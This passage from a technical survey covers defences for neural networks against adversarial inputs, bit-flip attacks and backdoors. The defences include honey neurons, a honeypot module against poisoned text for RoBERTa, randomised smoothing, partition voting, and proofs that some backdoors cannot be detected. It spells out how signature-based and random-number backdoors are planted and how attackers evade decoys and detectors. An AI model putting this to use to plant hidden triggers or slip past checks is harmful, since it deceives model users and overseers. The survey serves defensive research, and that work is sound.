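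Bryniarski, Hingun, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, then broke the trapdoor version with random sampling on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the detector, and every attack succeeded at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with the 2% originally reported. Even when the detector rejected half of all clean images, over 90% of attacks succeeded. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector. Trapdoors may still catch standard attacks, but they offer little protection against an attacker who expects them.

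### Decoy neurons for bit flips

The usual search for damaging bit flips starts with the bits that have the largest gradients. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so a defender can attract the search by making some activations larger. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, do this for a few randomly chosen "honey neurons". They multiply each neuron's activation a by a factor γ and divide its outgoing weights by γ. The next layer still receives

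(w/γ) · (γa) = wa,

apart from small rounding errors. But if a bit flip changes the stored weight by Δw, the error is now γaΔw instead of aΔw. With γ = 2 for the first coordinate of the small classifier, the weight becomes 1 and the input 2. Flipping the weight's top bit still lowers it by 4, so the score falls by 8, twice as much as before.

The defender uses checksums to monitor only the outgoing weights of the honey neurons. If a checksum doesn't match, the defender treats it as a sign of an attack and restores those weights from a protected copy. In tests on six image and speech networks, the honey neurons made up less than 1% of all neurons, except in the smallest network, where they made up 2.8%. The checks increased prediction time by 1.1% to 9.7%, and planting the decoys without retraining reduced clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

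The defence detected every attack in the main tests. It doesn't need to catch every flip, because one flip in a monitored weight is enough to detect an attack. In one attack on a VGG-16, 10 of the 13 flips hit monitored weights, and restoring those weights raised accuracy from 10.65% to 90.31%. In a ResNet-20, a defender who monitored random neurons would have had to cover at least half of them to detect 90% of attacks.

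Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but not which neurons were decoys. These attackers avoided the largest gradients, avoided or targeted the most active neurons, or ran the search many times and avoided neurons that attracted repeated flips. The table shows how many flips they needed to reduce a network to random guessing. Attackers could flip only one bit per page of memory. A repair counts as successful if accuracy returns to within 3 percentage points of the original.

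| Network | Flips needed, no decoys | Flips needed with decoys, unaware attacker | Flips needed with decoys, informed attackers | Informed attacks repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16 | 5 | 17–20 | 70–86% |
| VGG-16 | 41 | 22 | 60–80 | 86–90% |
| AlexNet | 16 | 13 | 17–31 | 78–82% |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 8 | 12–18 | 64–84% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 74–78% |
| WideResNet-28 | 6 | 3 | 7–11 | 72–76% |

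The decoys make most of these networks easier to damage, so an owner whose checks fail is worse off than one who never planted any. Informed attackers still set off the alarm every time, because some of their flips hit decoys they hadn't identified.

An attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are can avoid them. To counter this, Liu and colleagues turned every neuron in the most sensitive layers into a decoy and desensitised other sensitive neurons by setting γ = 0.5, which halves the effect of a flip there. On ResNet-20, this raised the number of flips needed from 14 to as many as 243 for an attacker who avoids both the decoys and the desensitised neurons. If the checksums cover only the decoys, an attacker could still use the desensitised neurons and might need fewer flips.

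All these attackers chose bits by their gradients. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, instead flip the sign bits of the largest weights in a network's early layers, which needs neither data nor gradients. With this attack or a variant that makes one pass through the network on random inputs, two flips reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%. Dividing the honey neurons' weights by γ makes them smaller, so a search for the largest weights would tend to miss them. Liu and colleagues left attacks that don't use gradients to future work.

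### A honeypot module for poisoned text

A defender can also use a decoy during its own training run. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) consider a developer who fine-tunes a language model on data that may contain a backdoor trigger. They attach a small classifier, the honeypot module, to the model's first layer. Early layers mostly represent words and phrases, which is enough to recognise a trigger but not to judge whether a film review is positive. The module therefore learns the poisoned examples quickly and the clean ones badly.

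Its loss widens this gap. If p is the probability that the module gives to an example's label, the loss is

(1 − p^q) / q,

with q = 0.5. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence and one with p = 0.04 keeps only 20%. Examples that the module already finds easy therefore dominate its training.

The developer prepares the module with one pass through the data, then starts training the main network. For each example, the developer divides the module's loss by the main network's average loss over the last 100 steps. If the ratio is below 0.1, the example has no effect on the main network. Suppose the main network's average loss is 0.5. A poisoned example on which the module has a loss of 0.02 gives a ratio of 0.04, so it has no effect. A clean example with a module loss of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.2 and counts in full. The method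 raises no alarm, and the developer discards the module after training.

The table shows results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on film reviews with 5% of the training data poisoned. Moderate fitting, the best of the five earlier defences tested, limits training so that the model learns the task but not the backdoor.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Moderate fitting | Honeypot module | Clean accuracy, no defence → honeypot |
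|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 100% | 16.35% | 6.56% | 94.61% → 93.71% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 52.15% | 7.71% | 94.38% → 92.39% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 60.52% | 20.87% | 93.92% → 93.15% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 59.11% | 22.90% | 94.49% → 93.34% |

The reviews have only two labels, so ordinary mistakes also count as successful attacks. The 6.56% success rate for the added word is close to the model's normal error rate, which suggests that this backdoor is almost gone. The higher rates for the style and sentence-structure triggers may reflect a remaining backdoor, but rewriting a review can also make its sentiment harder to recognise.

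Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the added word's success rate to 34.57%, and raising it to 0.4 reduced clean accuracy to 83.54%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the loss of clean accuracy.

An earlier defence for image models, *Trap and Replace* (2022), also confines the backdoor to one part of the network. Tang and colleagues say that it needs a second training stage on a small clean dataset and that their own method does not.

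### Searching away from the decoy

Trapdoors and honey neurons remain in the finished model, where an attacker can study them and change the search to avoid them. The honeypot module is a decoy for the defender's own training algorithm, which is not designed to avoid it. The attacker supplies the poisoned data before the module exists, but an attacker who anticipates the module can still choose poison that is harder to learn from the early layers.

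Tang and colleagues tried this by poisoning fewer examples, leaving half of the poisoned examples with their correct labels, and using only part of the trigger during training. Together, the three methods raised the attack success rate to 24.90% with the defence in place, compared with 91.22% without it. But the trigger was always an added sentence, which early layers can recognise. A trigger that depends on meaning, such as any review of a film about wartime, might be learnable only from later layers, in which case the module would miss it. Moving the module to later layers would not easily solve this, because the defence became weaker from layer 4 onwards.

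*Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey of backdoors in models that process networks of connected items, suggests using trapdoors in these models too. Its list of open problems includes attackers who check for a honeypot before attacking.

### Combining decoys with other defences

No published decoy appears to cover more than one of the three kinds of attack. Existing combinations pair a decoy with another defence against the same attack. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) combines honey neurons with training that leaves fewer weights sensitive to damage. With the same number of honey neurons, attackers needed twice as many bit flips to lower accuracy by 10% as they did without this training.

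*Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) combines honey neurons with hashes to protect graph neural networks. The researchers argue that the original honey-neuron method cannot confirm a full repair because it doesn't detect changes outside the decoys. Their hashes cover each layer and its rows and columns, so the defender can locate other damaged weights and check the repair. They also set many small weights to zero in advance. If an attacker changes one of these, resetting it to zero restores it exactly. Over 2,160 experiments, their method was 21.8% more likely than its competitors to return the network to its original state.

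A defender could use trapdoors, honey neurons and a honeypot module in the same system, but trapdoors may interfere with backdoor repair. When Shan and colleagues gave every label a trapdoor, Neural Cleanse found none of them, because it looks for one label that stands out. An attacker's backdoor in the same model could escape the test for the same reason. Repairs that train the model to resist adversarial perturbations would probably weaken the trapdoors along with the backdoor, so the defender would have to plant the trapdoors after the repair.

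## Guarantees from added noise and from voting

Decoys stop working once attackers learn to search around them, and the evidence for most other defences comes from tests against particular attacks. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, even if the attacker knows the defence. Many certificates for deep networks come from adding random noise or taking a vote among models.

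### Noise on the input

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To label an image x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Region-based classification takes the same kind of vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the result. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. No change with a Euclidean length below

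R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 · 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those with the same two probabilities. With two labels, this classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of length d then lowers the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since f might be that classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

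For the small classifier with weights (2, −1), noise of 0.5 leaves the input (1, 1) in class A 81% of the time. The formula gives a radius of 0.45, exactly the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

For a deep network, the defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, and uses a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B. These bounds limit the radius. If all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong.

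Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% for changes of length 0.5, 37% for length 1 and 12% for length 3. Clean accuracy fell across the three models, from 67% to 57% to 44%, because more noise extends the radius but also hides the image. A change of length 1 can move 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each. Moving every value in a standard ImageNet picture by 4 levels, the budget on the RobustBench leaderboard, gives a length of about 6.1. These certificates therefore cover much shorter changes than those used in ordinary tests of adversarially trained models.

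Smoothing may protect better in practice than the proof suggests. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) reports that smoothing defeated strong black-box attacks with much less noise and fewer samples than certification usually requires.

### Noise on the training data

To defend against poisoning, a defender can add the noise to the training data instead. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) does this for training labels. Its method amounts to flipping labels at random many times, training a classifier each time, and taking a vote among the classifiers. For linear classifiers, the defender can calculate the result of the vote without training them all.

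For backdoors, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add noise to the training images. They make up to 1,000 noisy versions of the training set, train a network on each and let the networks vote. The radius R now limits the combined length of all the changes to the training images:

√(|δ₁|² + … + |δₙ|²) < R.

If the attacker adds the same trigger to r images, the certificate covers it only if its length is below R/√r. With R = 0.64 and 100 poisoned images, the trigger must be shorter than 0.064. A 3 × 3 patch that turns black pixels white in a colour image has a length of 5.2. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 networks with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of only 1.23, so the certificate would not cover that patch even if it were added to only one training image.

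The proof guarantees that a training set with the trigger and one without it lead to the same label for a test input that contains the trigger. Both sets include the attacker's labels, so the proof does not cover the harm from wrong labels. The test input also contains the trigger in both cases, so if the trigger fools a clean model as an adversarial example would, the guarantee still holds but the answer is wrong. Weber and colleagues also proved a more general theorem that allows changes to the test input, but their backdoor certificates do not use that part.

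The tests used triggers of length 0.1 on images for which the backdoor had fooled an ordinary network. Certified accuracy was about 24% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and between 9% and 16% on Imagenette. Without the guarantee, the networks classified 30% to 43% of these images correctly. Activation clustering, which has no guarantee, did better on MNIST, with 57% to 64%, and worse on CIFAR-10, with 27% to 31%. The networks had already learned from other data, and the noisy sets contained only 0.1% of the training images, which is 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10.

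### Limits on weight changes

Smoothing also works on weights. For the small classifier and the input (1, 1), adding noise to the weights gives a certified radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to language models. A smoothed model is guaranteed to keep its measured abilities if later fine-tuning moves the weights by less than a certain distance. The guarantee is useful only if the model still performs well with noisy weights.

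The guarantee applies to ordinary fine-tuning, and extending it to bit flips would be difficult. Flipping the top bit in the small classifier changes a weight by 4, far more than 0.71. In a real network, noise strong enough to cover a change that large would overwhelm most of the weights.

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use bounds instead of noise. They assume that an attacker can change each weight in a layer by up to ε, then calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each output could take. If the lowest possible output for the correct class exceeds the highest possible output for every other class, no such attack can change the predicted label. A search then finds the largest ε for which this holds. The same approach can handle changes to several layers, but the calculation is more complicated because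 changes in one layer affect the inputs to the next.

They compared these limits with an attack that changes one layer so that the network misclassifies chosen images but keeps most of its other predictions. The table shows the results for the last four layers of a ten-layer, fully connected MNIST network.

| | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified change per weight | 0.000002 | 0.000026 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
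| Largest change made by the attack | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.073 |

Across four datasets, the attack's largest change was between 3 and 21,000 times the certified change. The certificates are valid, but they cover changes too small to rule out the attack. Much of the gap in the earlier layers arises because the method's bounds become looser with every layer they pass through. Each certificate also applies to only one unaltered input.

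### Voting among models trained on separate data

Adding noise to the training images defends against small changes to many of them, while *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against arbitrary changes to a limited number. It splits the training set into k parts, trains one model on each and returns the label with the most votes. A hash of each example determines which part it goes in, so adding or removing an example affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

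Suppose that 1,000 models give 600 votes to the winner and 300 to the runner-up. Each example that an attacker adds or removes can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the prediction survives 150 added or removed examples if that class is the winner, and 149 if it is the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because its hash may change and move it to another part. The prediction therefore survives 75 or 74 altered examples, respectively.

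The proof requires each model to depend only on the contents of its own part, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seed. The certificate has no sampling error and covers any change to the images and labels.

More parts allow a wider margin, but each model learns from fewer examples. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, each model had about 50 images, and the models' average accuracy was 76.97%. With 3,000 parts, each model had about 20 images, and average accuracy fell to 49.54%.

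Together, the 3,000 models reached a clean accuracy of 93.36%, and at least half of the test images were safe against 509 added or removed examples. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small samples. With 50 parts, clean accuracy was 70.16% and half of the images were safe against only 9 changes. With 1,000 parts, clean accuracy fell to 44.52%, so fewer than half of the images could be safe against even one change.

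If the attacker can change only labels, each model can learn its features from all the images and use labels only from its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version had 89.02% clean accuracy and certified half of the images against 392 flipped labels.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. The proof covers only changes to the training set, so it does not cover a trigger that works as an adversarial example. The same is true of RAB.

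Later methods use the same data more efficiently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models while still limiting its influence. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) lets the training examples closest to an input vote directly. With 1,000 poisoned MNIST examples, its certified accuracy was 40.8% higher than that of deep partition aggregation. There may be limited room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

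### A guarantee of detection

A user who downloads a finished model cannot retrain it on noisy or divided data. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) instead guarantees this user that a detector will raise an alarm if the model contains a certain kind of backdoor. The user needs a small clean dataset but not the training data.

The detector takes one image from each class, adds noise to many copies of each and records the share of copies that the model assigns to each label. It then averages each label's share over the images and takes the largest average. In a clean model with ten classes, the result should be close to 0.1. In an infected model, a small trigger that survives noise creates a region with the target label near every image, which raises that label's share. The defender sets the alarm threshold s by training a few clean models on the small dataset and computing the same number for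 each.

Let Δ be the greatest length of the trigger on the chosen images, and π the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that receive the target label. The smoothing argument shows that the detector will raise an alarm if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

With σ = 0.5, π = 0.95 and s = 0.3, it detects every trigger shorter than 1.08. A more reliable trigger increases π and is therefore easier to detect.

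Xiang and colleagues tested random triggers of length up to 0.75 that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The guarantee covered 98% of the infected models on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, 84% on house numbers and 40% on TinyImageNet. The detector caught 98% on CIFAR-10, 100% on traffic signs and house numbers, and 72% on TinyImageNet, with false alarm rates between 0% and 10%.

The user does not know Δ or π, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that a model is clean. An attacker can escape the guarantee by using a large trigger, a fragile trigger, several triggers, or several target labels. Xiang and colleagues suggest that certified detection could eventually catch strong backdoors while certified training disables weak ones. Neither guarantee would cover large triggers, because both limit the trigger's length.

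### Budgets and computing costs

The next table compares the guarantees. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the budgets and test images differ.

| Method and data | Attack covered | Certified result | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input smoothing, ImageNet | Input change of length 0.5 | 49% of images | 1 |
| RAB, CIFAR-10 | Training triggers of length 0.1 | About 24% of images that fooled an ordinary network | 1,000 |
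| Partition voting, CIFAR-10 | 9 examples added or removed | 50% of images | 50 |
| Partition voting, MNIST | 509 examples added or removed | 50% of images | 3,000 |
| Certified detection, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor with a trigger of length up to 0.75 | Alarm for 98% of infected models | A few small clean models |

Partition voting trains each model on only a small part of the data, which keeps the total training time down. Training all 50 CIFAR-10 models takes about 75 minutes on one GPU, and the 3,000 MNIST models take about 13.5 hours. But every prediction requires running all the models. Input smoothing needs only one model, which has to process many noisy copies of each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes less computationally demanding substitutes for such certificates, with "marginal" guarantees, a term that usually means they hold on average over inputs and not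 for each one.

### Why separate certificates do not add up

A certificate for inputs assumes that the weights are the ones the defender analysed, and a certificate for weights assumes an unaltered input. The small classifier has a certified radius of 0.45 for changes to the input (1, 1) and 0.71 for changes to the weights. The earlier joint attack, with the input (0.8, 1.2) and the weights (1.75, −1.25), makes changes of length 0.28 and 0.35. Each change is well within its certified radius, but together they produce the wrong label. Both proofs are still correct, because neither covers simultaneous changes to the input and the weights.

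Recomputing the certificate after an attack does not help. After a bit flip changes the weights to (−2, −1), the input (1, 1) scores −3, and smoothing certifies class B with a radius of 1.34. The infected classifier with weights (2, −1, −5) gives the triggered input (1, 1, 1) the attacker's label with a certified radius of 0.73. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

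### Joint certificates for training data and inputs

A joint certificate covers changes to both the training data and the test input in a single proof. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives such a certificate by combining partition voting with noise on the input. Its proof uses tools from differential privacy, which measures how much a random procedure's output can reveal about a change in its data.

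With N models, an attacker who adds or removes R examples can control at most a share q = R/N of the votes. The proof assumes that all of these votes turn against the winner, and that the remaining models face the worst input change of length d. If p_A is the winner's share of votes over all models and noisy copies, a prediction between two classes is safe when

(1 − q) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((p_A − q)/(1 − q)) − d/σ) > 1/2.

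For 1,000 models, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this gives the following limits.

| Examples added or removed | Longest input change covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.42 |
| 300 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0 |

The two budgets trade off against each other. A defender who relied on the separate certificates might wrongly expect simultaneous protection against nearly 400 poisoned examples and an input change of 0.64.

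The same paper certifies models trained with DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on the gradient and adds noise to every training step. Its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 produced joint guarantees. However, certifying DP-SGD requires training many models, and the guarantees can reduce accuracy.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each image, the change to its label and the change to the test input. They train each model on a small random sample of the data and add noise to the sample and the test input. On a task with only the digits 1 and 7, they certified over 45% of test images when the attacker could poison 2% of the training images and change each poisoned image and the test image by a length of up to 1. RAB's certified accuracy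 was trivial beyond 0.5% poisoning.

Sampling explains most of the difference. That task has about 13,000 training images, so 2% is 260 poisoned images, and the combined length of their changes is about 16. A random sample of 100 images would contain only about two poisoned ones, whose changes have a combined length of 1.4, so far less noise is enough to hide them.

However, the benefit of limiting the change to each image disappears quickly as the limit increases. On MNIST, the certificate for changes of up to length 2 was almost the same as for unlimited changes. Noise on the labels helped only in tasks with two classes. The method also takes a lot of computation because it uses 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

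Other certificates are derived by analysing the training calculation. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds the effect of a limited number of altered examples without modifying the training procedure. *FullCert* (2024) gives a deterministic guarantee that covers both training and prediction. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) provides certificates for graph neural networks.

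None of these joint certificates includes weight attacks, but the voting argument extends to them. A bit flip in one of 1,000 separately stored models can change at most one vote, just like an added training example. In the joint formula, R could therefore count poisoned examples and damaged models together, and the certificate would cover all three kinds of attack. This extension follows from the counting argument, but the papers do not state or test it. It holds only if the attacker cannot alter the program that counts the votes.

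## Theoretical limits on finding backdoors and verifying robustness

Partition voting cannot help a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier and can only test the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some settings no practical test can reveal whether the company has planted a backdoor.

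Their backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier and produces a secret key, and the other uses the key to change any input slightly so that it receives the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. As with attackers, a black-box tester has access only to the model's outputs, while a white-box tester also has access to its weights.

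### A backdoor that checks a signature

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, as with signed model files. The attacker takes any finished classifier h and adds a part that reads each input as a message w, a single bit y and a candidate signature σ. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the new classifier outputs the label that y stands for. Otherwise it outputs the same label as h. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs w together with the chosen y, then writes y and the signature into the input. A standard ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so a 2,048-bit signature could fit into the lowest bits of 1.4% of them, changing each by at most one brightness level.

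The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, a black-box tester cannot find any input on which the two classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature. Such an input is no easier to find with the weights, so trigger inversion fails too. But a white-box tester may notice the part of the classifier that checks signatures, so this backdoor is undetectable only to black-box testers.

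Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. No input the defender can produce triggers the signature check, so the gradients of its weights are typically zero. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to protect any network from gradient descent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. A change to any one weight affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero. A defender who can inspect the network could get around this by keeping only one copy.

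### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network. Hidden unit i computes

cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where the trainer draws gᵢ from a normal distribution and bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then leaves both fixed. The label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of these values.

The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, plus a whole number of periods, which has no effect. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the hidden value is 0.81. If gᵢ · s is 2.5, adding s to the input raises the 0.1 to 2.6, and the hidden value becomes −0.81. Every hidden value changes sign, so the weighted sum does too and the label flips.

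To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to notice an unusual pattern in the vectors gᵢ along one unknown direction. This is a form of the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. If they are as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even when given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A similar construction for random ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs, relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random network.

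The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a signed training log would show nothing wrong. The attack's weakness is that the trigger is always s, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover s by subtraction and reuse it.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes pre-trained models. It adds that Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to arbitrary networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. The technique remains impractical. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether an attacker could build the original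 construction with ordinary numerical libraries, and which parts are harder in practice than in theory. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect, so breaking a cryptographic assumption would not help.

### Robust classifiers and their backdoored twins

Suppose a training method produces classifiers without adversarial examples, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for this method. The backdoored classifier has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one, because such a test would detect the backdoor.

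The signature construction makes this true of every training method when testers have only black-box access. The proof for white-box testers covers networks with random features, even if the trainer fits the last layer with a method that certifies robustness.

Certificates can still be valid, but no valid certificate can cover the backdoored classifier, because its adversarial examples are real. An efficient method that certified only the robust twin would expose the undetectable backdoor, so any efficient, valid method must certify neither. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier from the original and certifying the new one.

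High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a model from an untrusted trainer is robust, because AutoAttack searches for weaknesses without the backdoor key that the trainer may have.

### Taking control of the randomness or the input

The white-box attack fails if the attacker cannot choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest. The trainer would also have to prove that it used those numbers and ran the agreed algorithm, and producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This could work for a client who only rents computing power, but it is much harder if the client also depends on the trainer's expertise.

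A client can also apply randomised smoothing, which weakens any trigger much smaller than the added noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or encode the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out that a malicious trainer can also defeat smoothing by making the model mislabel everything near one chosen input, which hardly changes accuracy on ordinary data.

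### Triggers and natural features

A different limit applies to defenders who control the training but did not collect the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without some assumption about the structure of the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. For example, a few hundred photographs labelled "boat" might contain a small yellow buoy. An attacker may have added the buoys, or boats may often appear near them. If the images and labels are the same in both cases, the defender cannot tell which happened by analysing the dataset, however much computing power they have.

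Filters for poisoned data therefore depend on assumptions, often unstated, such as that poisoned images are outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. From this they derive a detection algorithm with a theoretical guarantee and report that it works well in practice. An attacker could try to evade it with a trigger weaker than some natural feature, though such a trigger might also be less reliable. Defenders can also use information from outside the dataset, such as who took the photographs, which could reveal whether the buoys were really there.

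### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their methods treat the suspicious model as a mostly reliable source of answers. The defender can verify the model's average accuracy with a small labelled sample, so the attacker can corrupt its answers on chosen inputs but not on a large share of random ones.

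Suppose the correct output is the score 2x₁ − x₂, and the attacker has made the model return −4 at (1, 1). The defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through (1, 1), such as (2, 0) and (3, −1), and gets 4 and 7. The score falls by 3 with each step towards (1, 1), so the correct value there must be 1. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results, in case some of the random points are corrupted too.

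The method chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the possible inputs. It needs no labelled data beyond that used for the accuracy check, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of input coordinates n. However, extending the line magnifies errors. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic version needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is δ/61,440. A version for polynomials of degree d queries d + 1 points per line and magnifies errors much more.

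Another of their methods produces a whole clean model. It applies when the inputs are strings of bits and the correct labels are close to a sum of a few parity functions, each with a substantial coefficient, as with shallow decision trees. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain the same large terms, so the defender can find them by querying the suspicious model, then estimate their coefficients from trusted data. The resulting model is almost the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

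The guarantees hold for any accurate model, but only on tasks where the inputs are uniformly distributed and the labels follow one of these simple patterns. Photographs do not meet the first condition, since uniformly random pixels look like static. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can beat retraining from scratch on every task. If the correct labels have no pattern, each query reveals the label of only one input.

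### Detecting triggers in simple classes of model

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has to judge a single input at prediction time. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks a function f from a known class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger x*.
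3. The attacker picks another function f* from the class that gives x* a different label but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in the plane, because a line can separate some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four in all sixteen.

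The winning strategy resembles partition voting. The defender labels small random samples with the received function, trains a new function on each, and lets the new functions vote on the suspicious input. Most samples contain no input that the attacker changed, so the vote usually matches f. If the vote differs from the received function's label, the defender rejects the input. For a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the strategy fails at most about 1.5% of the time when the VC dimension is 1,000, but there is no guarantee when the dimension is a million. Large networks have very high VC dimensions, so the theorem guarantees little for them unless the backdoor changes extremely few inputs.

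Computing time adds another limit. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, the defender can also detect triggers efficiently for that class. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

For some classes, defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. When inputs are uniformly random bits, about one in a million reaches any given leaf 20 tests deep, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of inputs that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf, so the defender can reject inputs that reach one.

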